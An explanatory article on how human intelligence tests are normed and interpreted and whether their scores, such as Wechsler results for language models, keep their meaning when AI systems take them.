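# Human Intelligence Tests Applied to AI Systems, and What Uneven Scores Say About General Intelligence

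## What intelligence tests measure in people

An intelligence test is a standardised set of tasks that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. Schools use the results to place children, and clinicians and courts use them when judging intellectual disability. In recent years researchers have also given these tests to AI systems, mainly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The systems often beat nearly everyone on some parts of a test and do badly on others. Many people treat these results as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but they disagree about what the results show. Part of that disagreement comes from one that psychologists have had since 1904 about what a test score measures in people.

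### How a test is built and scored

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) came out in 2024, is a standard example of an intelligence test. Its smallest unit is the item, a single question or puzzle. Items of one kind make up a subtest, such as defining words, copying a pattern with blocks, or repeating a string of digits. Several different subtests given together form a test battery. The WAIS-5 has 20 subtests, according to *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025), a fact sheet from its publisher, Pearson.

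*Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) describes the five index scores calculated from the main subtests. Verbal Comprehension covers problems put in words, Visual Spatial covers spatial puzzles, and Fluid Reasoning covers unfamiliar kinds of problems. Working Memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and Processing Speed is quickness at easy tasks. Seven of the subtests also combine into one overall score, the Full Scale IQ.

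Some tests have a fixed standard, such as whether a child can read a passage aloud within set time and error limits. But most psychological tests rank people against other people, so a count of correct answers means little without norms, which are the distribution of scores in a reference sample. For one such sample, Pearson tested 2,020 people in 2023 and early 2024, choosing them to match the US census on five demographic variables.

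Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, explain the conversion that follows. The test-maker first finds the person's percentile, the share of people of the same age who scored lower. The next step is to find the point on a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has that share of the area below it. That point is a number of standard deviations from the mean, usually written z. Then:

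IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Someone at the 98th percentile is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so their score is 100 + 15 × 2.05, or about 131. The 77th percentile corresponds to a score of 111. The index scores use the same scale.

The bell curve in IQ scores comes from the conversion of raw scores to IQs. Raw scores often have a different shape, bunching at the top of an easy test or at the bottom of a hard one. The conversion takes a person's rank within a comparison group and assigns it the matching position on a bell curve. A person with an IQ of 130 therefore does not have 30% more of anything than a person with an IQ of 100, and an IQ has no meaning apart from the group used to rank it.

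This matters most at the extremes. The normal curve implies the following:

| Score | Standard deviations above the mean | People expected to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million |
| 210 | 7.3 | 1 in 9 trillion |

No publisher tests 20 million people, so very high scores are extrapolated from the normal curve and rest on data from hardly anyone. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a technical report on the children's version of the Wechsler test, reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm sample reached 150 on any composite score, yet it includes tables that run up to 210. On the normal curve, fewer than one person among all who have ever lived would be expected to score that high. Raiford and colleagues made the tables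 to help psychologists tell very gifted young children apart, and they can help with that. Lenhard and colleagues also found, when they fitted norms to their own reading and vocabulary tests, that common methods misfit the data at the top and bottom of the range. A test can also run out of hard items. If someone answers all of them correctly, their ability is at or above the test's ceiling, and no formula can recover how far above.

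Norms also go out of date, because Americans' scores against a fixed set of norms have traditionally risen by a few points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. An IQ therefore compares a person with one population at one time. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) examines the trend for the newest edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale.

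### The positive manifold

A psychologist who gives a whole battery of tests gets an ability profile, which shows the separate scores side by side. Ordinary profiles are uneven. For example, the child in a sample *WISC-V Score Report* for the children's Wechsler test has a visual-spatial score of 111 (77th percentile), a working-memory score of 82 (12th percentile), and a Full Scale IQ of 97.

Across many people, though, scores on all mental tests correlate positively, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, noticed the same pattern in school, where children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, rank it among the most replicated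 findings in psychological science.

Spearman's explanation was a single general factor, g. Statistically, g is a weighted sum of the test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation the tests share. (Factor analysis and principal component analysis do this in slightly different ways.) In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of all the variation in a battery, according to the review in Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For example, if ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variation.

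g is also stable and useful. Krakauer cites work in which batteries that different people had built independently gave g scores correlating above 0.95, and other work in which g predicted job performance, education and health.

If two tests have a correlation of 0.4, a person who scores 130 on one has an expected score of 112 on the other (0.4 × 30 = 12), which is well above the average of 100. But scores vary widely around 112, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points, so about one such person in five will score below 100 on the second test.

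Raiford and colleagues report scores for 108 children whom psychologists had identified as highly gifted. Their average was 141 in verbal comprehension, 122 in working memory and 113 in processing speed. Some of that difference must come from selection, because verbally brilliant children are more likely to be noticed as gifted. Still, the group was above average on all five indexes. One child had a processing speed score of 66, around the 1st percentile, although no child in the group had a Full Scale IQ below 102. In people, then, a high score on one ability is evidence that the others are high too, but it can be badly misleading for any one person.

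### Is g a cause or a summary?

Researchers agree that scores on different intelligence tests correlate, but they disagree about why. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) illustrate the dispute with two comparisons. Readings from several thermometers correlate because one real thing, temperature, drives them all. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it doesn't cause them to move. The dispute is over whether g, the general factor, is a common cause like temperature or a summary like the index.

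Spearman thought the general factor, like temperature, measured something real, which he described as mental energy. Later candidates include mental speed and the efficiency of neurons. A cause of this kind would be a simple explanation for the positive manifold, the pattern of positive correlations among test scores. But after a century of research, psychologists have not agreed on what the cause is, and the statistics don't require one. If all the correlations are positive, the calculation will always produce a general factor, whatever caused the correlations.

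Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916, now called sampling theory. He proposed that the mind has many small processes and that any test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 independent processes and each test uses a random 400. Two tests will then share about 160, and 160 out of 400 gives a correlation of 0.4. The model produces a positive manifold without including a general ability. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who both defended g, objected that some very narrow tests are strongly related to g, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, even though the tasks obviously overlap. They added that brain damage can destroy one specific ability, whereas under sampling theory it should cause a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that the facts behind these objections are solid.

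In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, a more specific version of Thomson's idea. It holds that nearly every kind of test draws on a shared set of general-purpose processes, mostly executive ones such as controlling attention, along with processes specific to words or space. The theory attributes the correlations between scores to this overlap. On this view, Schmank and colleagues write, g is the consequence of the correlations, and there is no such thing as general cognitive ability.

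Mutualism moves the explanation into childhood. Van der Maas and others introduced it in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), borrowing equations that ecologists use for species that help each other grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to learn words. If xᵢ is the level of ability i, the model is:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

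The first term is growth at rate aᵢ towards the ability's own limit, Kᵢ, which depends on genes and environment. The second is the help that ability i gets from each other ability j, with strength Mᵢⱼ. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the rest. The limits in the model are uncorrelated: a child with a high limit for vocabulary is no likelier than any other child to have a high one for reasoning. The adult abilities correlate all the same, because each has been feeding the others for years. Weak links between only some of the abilities are enough.

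Gilles Gignac has objected that g appears stable from about age three, when mutualism predicts it should still be forming. Van der Maas and Kan published a rebuttal. Test scores alone may never settle whether g is a single cause, since a mutualism model with equal links can predict the same correlations as a model with one general cause. Schmank and colleagues cite work in which network models, which suit mutualism and process overlap, fitted test data better than a hierarchy with g at the top. This gives those two theories some support, but much of the work comes from the researchers who developed them, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that all of these mechanisms may operate together.

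Some test-makers also support the idea of g as a summary. Kevin McGrew is the lead author of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, a competitor of the Wechsler tests. In a podcast interview that he announced in McGrew (2026), *Beyond IQ*, he discusses why g may be more like an engine's horsepower than a biological entity. Horsepower can be measured and predicts how a car will perform, but it isn't a physical part of the engine.

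### Broad and narrow abilities

Test designers don't have to settle that dispute, but they do have to decide which abilities to test. Most use Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Carroll surveyed decades of factor analyses and in 1993 arranged the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (finding the rule behind some examples) and associative memory (linking two unrelated things). The middle level groups narrow abilities that correlate especially closely into broad abilities, and the top level is g. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all major individually administered intelligence tests adopted this design around the turn of the century.

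The best-known broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which is solving new problems without a learned routine, and crystallised knowledge, which is the words and facts a person has learned. Working memory and processing speed are two others.

Fluid reasoning and verbal comprehension change differently with age. Winter, Dale and colleagues compared adults of different ages in the WAIS-5 norm sample, weighting the groups to account for differences in schooling. Fluid reasoning was highest at 20–24. Verbal comprehension, which is mostly crystallised knowledge, peaked at 45–54 and held fairly steady into the early seventies. The study compared different people at each age rather than following the same people through life, but earlier studies found the same pattern. A single general ability could not easily decline and hold steady at the same time, so even a firm believer in g needs a middle level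 of broad abilities.

A person can also train a narrow ability without improving their other abilities. Someone who spends months memorising strings of digits will do very well on that subtest. The score still measures their digit memory accurately, but it is a much weaker sign of their other abilities, because the link between abilities holds for people who developed them in the usual way.

### What "general" means in AGI

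The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence," in a 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations." He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

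The name spread separately, through a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2001 or 2002. Its working title was "Real AI", and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system's makers had not foreseen. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel says one strength of the name is that it recalls the g factor, but he admits that "general" is awkward because no real intelligence is good at everything.

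More recent definitions compare AI systems with people. Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills, and they take their list of abilities from CHC theory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

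"General" means different things in g and AGI, though Goertzel liked the echo between the terms. In psychology, as Krakauer points out, general intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. These correlations are calculated across a population, so one person has a profile of abilities but no g factor. In AGI, "general" describes the breadth of a single system's abilities. The distinction rarely matters when testing people, because almost every adult can talk, plan a trip, recognise a face and remember last week, and the tests only measure differences on top of that shared base. It matters for machines because they can excel at one task without having that base, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing else.

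In people, a high score on one test is evidence of high scores on others. Whether the same is true of a machine depends partly on whether the test still measures the same ability when a machine takes it, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Even if it does, inferring one ability from another needs a justification, and each account of g bases that justification on something found in humans. If g is a biological cause, a machine may have no counterpart to it. If tests correlate because they draw on the same mental processes, a machine may solve them with processes that overlap differently. If abilities correlate because they helped each other develop through childhood, the inference depends on whether anything similar happens in training. Scores do correlate across AI models, as Krakauer reports, but those correlations have to be explained by how the models were made and can't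 be inferred from the human ones.

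## Whether a human test keeps its meaning when a machine takes it

The stronger the correlation between two tests, the better one score predicts the other. Suppose tests A and B correlate at 0.6 in people, instead of the 0.4 in the earlier example, and count every score in standard deviations from the mean. The best prediction of a person's score on B is then:

predicted B = r × A

Here r is the correlation. Someone who is 3 standard deviations above the mean on A has a predicted score of 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, on B. People with the same score on A still differ on B, and the standard deviation of their scores around the prediction is:

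√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8

On the IQ scale, a person who scores 145 on A is predicted to score 127 on B, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Only about one such person in 80 scores below average on B, so a very high score on A is good evidence about B.

All of that evidence comes from r, which depends on the population of people tested as well as on the two tests. Suppose the formula is applied to a pocket calculator whose arithmetic is 10 standard deviations above the human mean. It predicts a vocabulary 6 standard deviations above the mean, although a calculator has no vocabulary. Setting r to zero doesn't help, because the formula then predicts the vocabulary of an average person. The human correlation is therefore no basis for predicting a calculator's vocabulary. It is no basis for predicting a language model's abilities either, unless there is some reason to think that abilities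 go together in the model as they do in people.

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence tests have no validity for machines. Practice can raise one score without raising others, as it does for someone who memorises strings of digits. The College Board, which runs the SAT college admission exam, reports that 20 hours of practice adds 115 points to a student's score. A language model's training text contains far more practice material than a student could cover in that time, including many similar tests and the sources that test-makers drew on. The paper's conclusion is too strong, because its argument doesn't apply to test items unlike anything in the training text. But the argument does explain how a correlation that holds in people could vanish in a model trained on so much practice material.

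### A short program with an average IQ

Long before language models, a student project showed how little a machine needs in order to get an ordinary IQ score. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe about 960 lines of code in the programming language Perl. The program searched each question for keywords, such as "number" together with "sequence", to decide what type of question it was. Then it applied fixed rules for that type. Given a number sequence, it checked for a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time, and calculated the next term. It also solved puzzles like "wi..nt", which ask for letters that finish one word and begin another, by searching a word list. (One answer is "re", for "wire" and "rent".)

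The program had no method for picture puzzles, number grids, odd-one-out questions or several other common types. Where it couldn't take a question that had n answer options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a format it could handle. Its scores on twelve tests were as follows:

| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
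| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.3 |

These tests came from popular books and websites rather than batteries that a psychologist gives in person, and working out what a question means is part of the difficulty for a human test-taker. The average of 96 therefore overstates the program's ability. Even so, a person who scores 112.5 has done better than about 80% of people, and anyone who knew only that score would expect them to be able to follow a conversation or plan a trip, neither of which the program could do.

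The scores were also very uneven. Sanghi and Dowe found that the program did well on tests heavy in mathematics and logic and badly on tests that needed language or general knowledge, and they remark that people often show the reverse. A psychologist who saw all the scores would have known the pattern was odd. So the experiment is strong evidence against trusting a single IQ score from a machine, but weaker evidence against giving machines a varied set of tests.

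### Why Dowe and Hernández-Orallo rejected IQ tests for machines

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged the makers of Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to let it take a new set of IQ tests that he and his colleagues would assemble. At the easier level, programmers could see the types of test in advance. At the harder level they could not, and Detterman said that only a computer that passed this level "could be said to be truly intelligent."

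In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied that a toy program had already passed some IQ tests, including ones it had not seen before. Detterman's colleagues could easily find questions it would fail, but programmers would then improve it, and the psychologists would have to find new ones. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Reading distorted letters separates people from current software, but nobody thinks it measures intelligence. A battery of questions chosen because machines fail them would have the same defect.

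Their deeper objection is that no natural group of machines could serve as a norm sample. A programmer can build a machine with almost any combination of abilities, so "the average machine" means nothing until somebody decides which machines to count. Without a population, test-makers can't define a hard item as one that few machines solve, and they can't calculate a test's g loading, its correlation with the general factor.

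How strongly a test indicates general ability in people, its g loading, was no guide to what a machine needed to pass it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that specialised, unintelligent programs did not succeed first at the tasks with low g loadings. The Perl program did well at completing series, which has a very high g loading in people, while machines failed for years at reading distorted letters, which presumably has a very low one.

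They wanted machines to take "universal" tests instead, suitable for people, animals and machines alike, with difficulty derived from mathematics rather than from a norm sample. In the 1990s Hernández-Orallo had helped build a test with that kind of difficulty scale, the C-test, though it was aimed at people and was not universal. It consists of sequences graded by the length of the shortest program that can generate them. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program did slightly better than people on this test too, so a mathematical measure of difficulty did not prevent a narrow program from doing well. The "yet" in their title reflects a hope that psychologists and AI researchers would eventually work out something better together, and they thought most of psychology's methods would carry over.

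Researchers can now calculate correlations across thousands of language models, but Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the factors they extract are often proxies for model size.

### The definition of measurement invariance

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before machines took their tests, because a test that works for one group of people may not work for another. Their usual model of a test item is:

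Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

- Xᵢ is the score on item i.
- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the test-taker's level of the trait, such as fluid reasoning. Nobody can observe it directly.
- αᵢ is the intercept, the expected score of someone whose trait level is zero, which here means average.
- λᵢ is the loading, the amount by which the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit.
- εᵢ is error, meaning everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a lapse of attention.

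The same equation can describe a whole test. If the average person solves 10 of 20 puzzles and each extra standard deviation of reasoning ability adds 2, then α is 10 and λ is 2. Leaving error aside, a person who solves 14 is 2 standard deviations above average. Suppose a language model has memorised the answers to half of the puzzles and has to reason about the others. It gets 10 for certain, and its expected score on the rest is half of what a person with the same reasoning ability would get on the full test, or 5 + ξ. Its equation is therefore 15 + ξ, and if it scores 14, its reasoning is 1 standard deviation *below* the human average. A model that had memorised every answer would score 20 whatever its reasoning ability. Both models' scores are correct counts of puzzles solved, but using the human equation to convert them into levels of reasoning gives the wrong answer.

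Measurement invariance rules this out. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives a definition that he credits to Gideon Mellenbergh. In the notation above, it is:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

F is the distribution of scores, meaning the probability of scoring at or below each possible value. The vertical bar means "given that", y is any level of the trait, and g is the test-taker's group. The equation has to hold for every score, trait level and group. If you know someone's trait level, also knowing their group doesn't help you predict their score.

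One weaker version of the property requires only that the loadings match between groups. The items are then equally sensitive to the trait in both groups, but one group may still get extra marks at every level of the trait. To compare levels between groups, the intercepts have to match as well. Most headlines about AI and intelligence tests compare levels, such as the claim that a model reasons better than 98% of people.

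Invariance can fail even between quite similar people. Meredith analysed 12 mental tests taken by 86 women and 71 men in long-running studies in Berkeley. All were aged about 53, and most were bright and well educated. The same three factors described both sexes, but the model fitted well only when he allowed some tests to have different intercepts for men and women. One of these was a Wechsler subtest of general information. He attributed that difference to the men's better education, which affected their scores separately from the three abilities. Wu, Li and Zumbo, writing about comparisons between countries, warn that comparability "should never be naively assumed."

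Meredith's definition also starts with a parent population for which measuring the trait with this test is "deemed appropriate". The groups being compared, such as men and women, are parts of that population. Before researchers can ask whether a reasoning test is invariant between people and language models, they need grounds for thinking that the test can measure reasoning in both.

### The case for abandoning human tests

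In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use this theory to argue against evaluating AI with human tests. They compare an AI's score on a human test to the reading from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

Sühr and colleagues start their argument from how psychologists make a test. Test-makers propose a trait, write items that should reflect it, give the items to a sample from a particular population, and estimate each item's loading, which is how strongly it reflects the trait. They revise the items until the model fits, and only then use the test to score individuals. A language model doesn't come from the population that supplied the loadings, so there is no reason to assume the loadings hold for it. Sühr and colleagues call this problem population mismatch.

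The other difficulty, construct mismatch, would remain even if the loadings agreed. Psychologists derived traits such as extraversion from differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Language models may differ from one another in other ways, so the human trait may describe them poorly or be meaningless for them. Sühr and colleagues conclude that treating a model's score as a measurement of the human trait, without revalidating the test for models, is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the score describes.

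A correlation with older intelligence benchmarks is not enough to show that a new benchmark measures machine intelligence. If the older benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that the new one doesn't either. Scores on all of them might reflect the amount of computation used in training.

The same worry applies to comparisons between language models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer can raise a model's overall score by training it further on law, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that this makes the model more generally intelligent.

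One example is a personality questionnaire item that asks how far respondents agree that they are "inventive" and find clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. The item's loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people, but 0.25 when Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4. The trait therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item (the loading squared), but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

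This example is weaker than it looks because it compares 470 different people with 100 runs of one model, whose answers varied through random sampling. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the small changes between attempts probably wouldn't follow the pattern of differences between people either, but that wouldn't mean the person had no personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They had to drop 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time.

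Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoid this problem by treating each of 17 models as an individual and comparing its answers with its behaviour. They gave the models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then set them related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts for people, but they didn't predict what the models did in the tasks. For sexism and racism, the relationship was sometimes reversed, with models that gave less prejudiced answers behaving in a more prejudiced way.

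Only part of this carries over to intelligence tests. A personality or attitude questionnaire relies on the test-taker's description of its own behaviour, and a language model can produce an agreeable description that has little to do with what it does. An intelligence test requires the behaviour itself, such as solving a new matrix puzzle, so the result doesn't depend on how the model describes its ability. The failures that Jung and colleagues found are good evidence against self-report tests for machines, but for ability tests they are mainly a reason to check for similar problems. The objections that apply in full to ability tests are the theoretical ones about loadings, intercepts and populations, along with the example of the Perl program.

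The argument also doesn't fully support the slogan. Reading a model's score as a level of a human trait requires invariance, which hardly anyone has established. That reading is therefore unwarranted, though it could still be true. The argument doesn't rule out giving models the tests. Sühr and colleagues object to the interpretation, but they write that comparing models with people on human tests "can offer valuable insights into LLM capabilities."

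### Would tests made for AI be better?

Sühr and colleagues instead want tests built for AI from the start, which would measure traits that distinguish AI systems from one another. They list some advantages that AI researchers have over psychologists. A researcher can reorder the answer options and ask the same model again without it remembering the first attempt, control what it is trained on, or alter its internal parameters to find out whether the supposed trait causes the scores.

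A test designed for AI still has the problem of populations. It needs a sample to calibrate it on, and Sühr and colleagues leave open whether one model counts as an individual or a population. A public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, and new models may make any sample out of date. A test designed for machines also might not predict their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that even on a questionnaire made for language models, the models' descriptions of themselves differed from what they did.

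Common definitions of AGI use what an educated adult can do as the standard. A test that measures only how AI systems differ from one another could be excellent science, but it couldn't show whether any of them had reached that standard. Showing that requires some comparison with people on the same tasks.

### What a system can do, whatever its methods

That comparison may not need a shared trait. Burnell and colleagues propose a list of abilities for measuring progress towards AGI. The list concerns what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. People, for example, read through their eyes, while a language model receives text directly in coded form. Burnell and colleagues ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They also set aside human memory mechanisms, such as short-term storage, and ask how well the system keeps track of information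 over time. On this functional view, a calculator is better than people at multiplication, even though it uses a different method.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, put a similar idea into mathematics. Let Q be a collection of tasks with a probability for each, and let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. They define the model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from Q:

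generality = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

The formula contains no term for intelligence or any other hidden trait, so invariance has nothing to apply to. This is a serious answer to Sühr and colleagues, because if AGI means breadth of performance, one can measure that breadth directly.

But the formula depends on Q, and an IQ battery is a poor sample of the tasks people care about. Repeating digits backwards and copying patterns with blocks have little use in themselves. Psychologists chose them because people who do them well also tend to do many more useful things well. Without those human correlations, we know only that the system can repeat digits backwards. The functional reply works much better for tests whose tasks matter in themselves, such as finding the errors in a contract, than for the short puzzles in an intelligence test. Burnell and colleagues concede part of this when they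 write that researchers still need to show how each ability on their list relates to real-world performance.

It is also hard to say what a system can do while ignoring how it does it. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A panel of investigators ruled out trickery, and many experts believed that the horse could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression. The claim that Hans could do arithmetic didn't mention his method, but Pfungst discovered it was false only by guessing at another method and testing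 for it.

Clinicians routinely check whether a test score reflects the ability being tested. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) explains that a low score on a memory test may come from poor memory, distraction or faking. One check for faking offers two possible answers to each question. Someone with no memory at all would get about half of them right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. The paper proposes that an AI's score should likewise count as evidence of an ability only after separate checks have ruled out the other ways of producing it. For language models, one of those ways is remembering the test. Burnell and colleagues agree that contaminated data can make results misleading, and they recommend keeping test items private.

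Finally, the functional view doesn't support claims of human-like thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) distinguishes systems that only match people's outputs from systems whose internal workings also correspond to people's, and criticises the habit of explaining the first kind in human terms. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts Hilary Putnam's functionalist argument that a machine could have a mental state if it carried out the right kind of computational process. Two systems can give identical answers on a test by different processes, so a test score alone doesn't show that a system meets Putnam's condition.

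Invariance is therefore essential for some claims about a machine's score and irrelevant to others:

| Claim about an AI system | What it needs besides the score | Needs invariance? |
|---|---|---|
| It got more items right than 98% of people | The same items, conditions and scoring for both | No |
| It can solve new problems of this kind | Unseen items in varied formats, and checks for other routes to the answer | No |
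| Its fluid reasoning is above that of 98% of people | Evidence that the score reflects the same trait in the same way | Yes |
| It will be good at other things too | Correlations measured in comparable AI systems, or direct tests of the other things | Not if the evidence comes from AI systems |
| It solves the problems as people do | Evidence about its internal process | Yes, and invariance alone is not enough |

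*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly distinguishes attributes that a test can measure directly from theoretical properties, such as a general capability, which need a tested theory as well as a score. Most reports of a high machine IQ give evidence for the first claim in the table, then assert the third or fourth.

AGI requires breadth, so a system falls short if it can't do even one important thing that ordinary adults can do. A low score can therefore show that a system isn't AGI, even without invariance or any correlation between abilities, whereas no single high score can establish breadth. But the low score has to reflect a real lack of ability. A model may instead fail because it can't read the picture containing the puzzle, or because it declines to answer. On standard human questionnaires, major language models have had refusal rates of nearly 30%.

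## IQ batteries given to language models

In March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal questions from a Wechsler adult test. According to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), a Chinese news report, ChatGPT got a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.9% of people, but it couldn't name the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist had to skip the non-verbal parts because ChatGPT couldn't see, hear or handle objects. A year later several models could take images as input, so researchers could give them most of a battery.

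### The Wechsler test in 2024

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues gave ten models the WAIS-IV. They turned each question into a prompt, keeping the instructions and worked example from the test manual. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared the scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues replaced Block Design, which requires the test-taker to move real cubes, with Figure Weights, a set of puzzles about balancing scales. They dropped the processing speed tests from the battery because they saw no way to measure speed that would keep the comparison with people fair. A Full Scale IQ requires a processing speed score, so they could not calculate a Full Scale IQ for any of the models.

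Turning the questions into prompts also changed what some of them measure. In Digit Span, an examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person has to remember it. A model has the digits in its prompt the whole time it is answering, which Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge is an advantage. This is more like copying digits off a sheet of paper than remembering them. Other choices worked against the models. For example, the researchers left in phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear.

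Six of the models could read images and so took all three remaining parts. Percentiles are in brackets:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (above 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 52 (below 0.1) |
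| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (above 99.9) | 50 (below 0.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |

The four text-only models mostly followed the same pattern on the two parts they could take. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report that most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile in working memory and the 98th in verbal comprehension, while perceptual reasoning scores fell between the 0.1th and the 10th. The smaller models did worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash was at the 82nd percentile in verbal comprehension, and Gemini Nano, which Google designed to run on small devices, was at the 23rd in verbal comprehension and the 37th in working memory.

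The working memory scores are a poor measure of how good the best models were, because the test didn't include hard enough items. All ten models repeated nine digits forwards, the longest string in the test, but so do 17.5% of people in their late twenties.

Gemini Nano had the strangest results in the study. It repeated nine digits forwards but could reverse only three, which put it at the 2nd percentile for digits backwards. About 1% of people have a gap that large between the two tasks. It also failed every item that required sorting a mix of letters and numbers.

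Among the perceptual reasoning subtests, the models did worst on Picture Completion, where the test-taker has to identify what is missing from an image, such as a woman's shadow when the sign next to her casts one. All six models scored at the 0.1th percentile. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th percentile on the matrix puzzles subtest and the 50th on the balancing scales subtest. Its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had been at or near the bottom on both.

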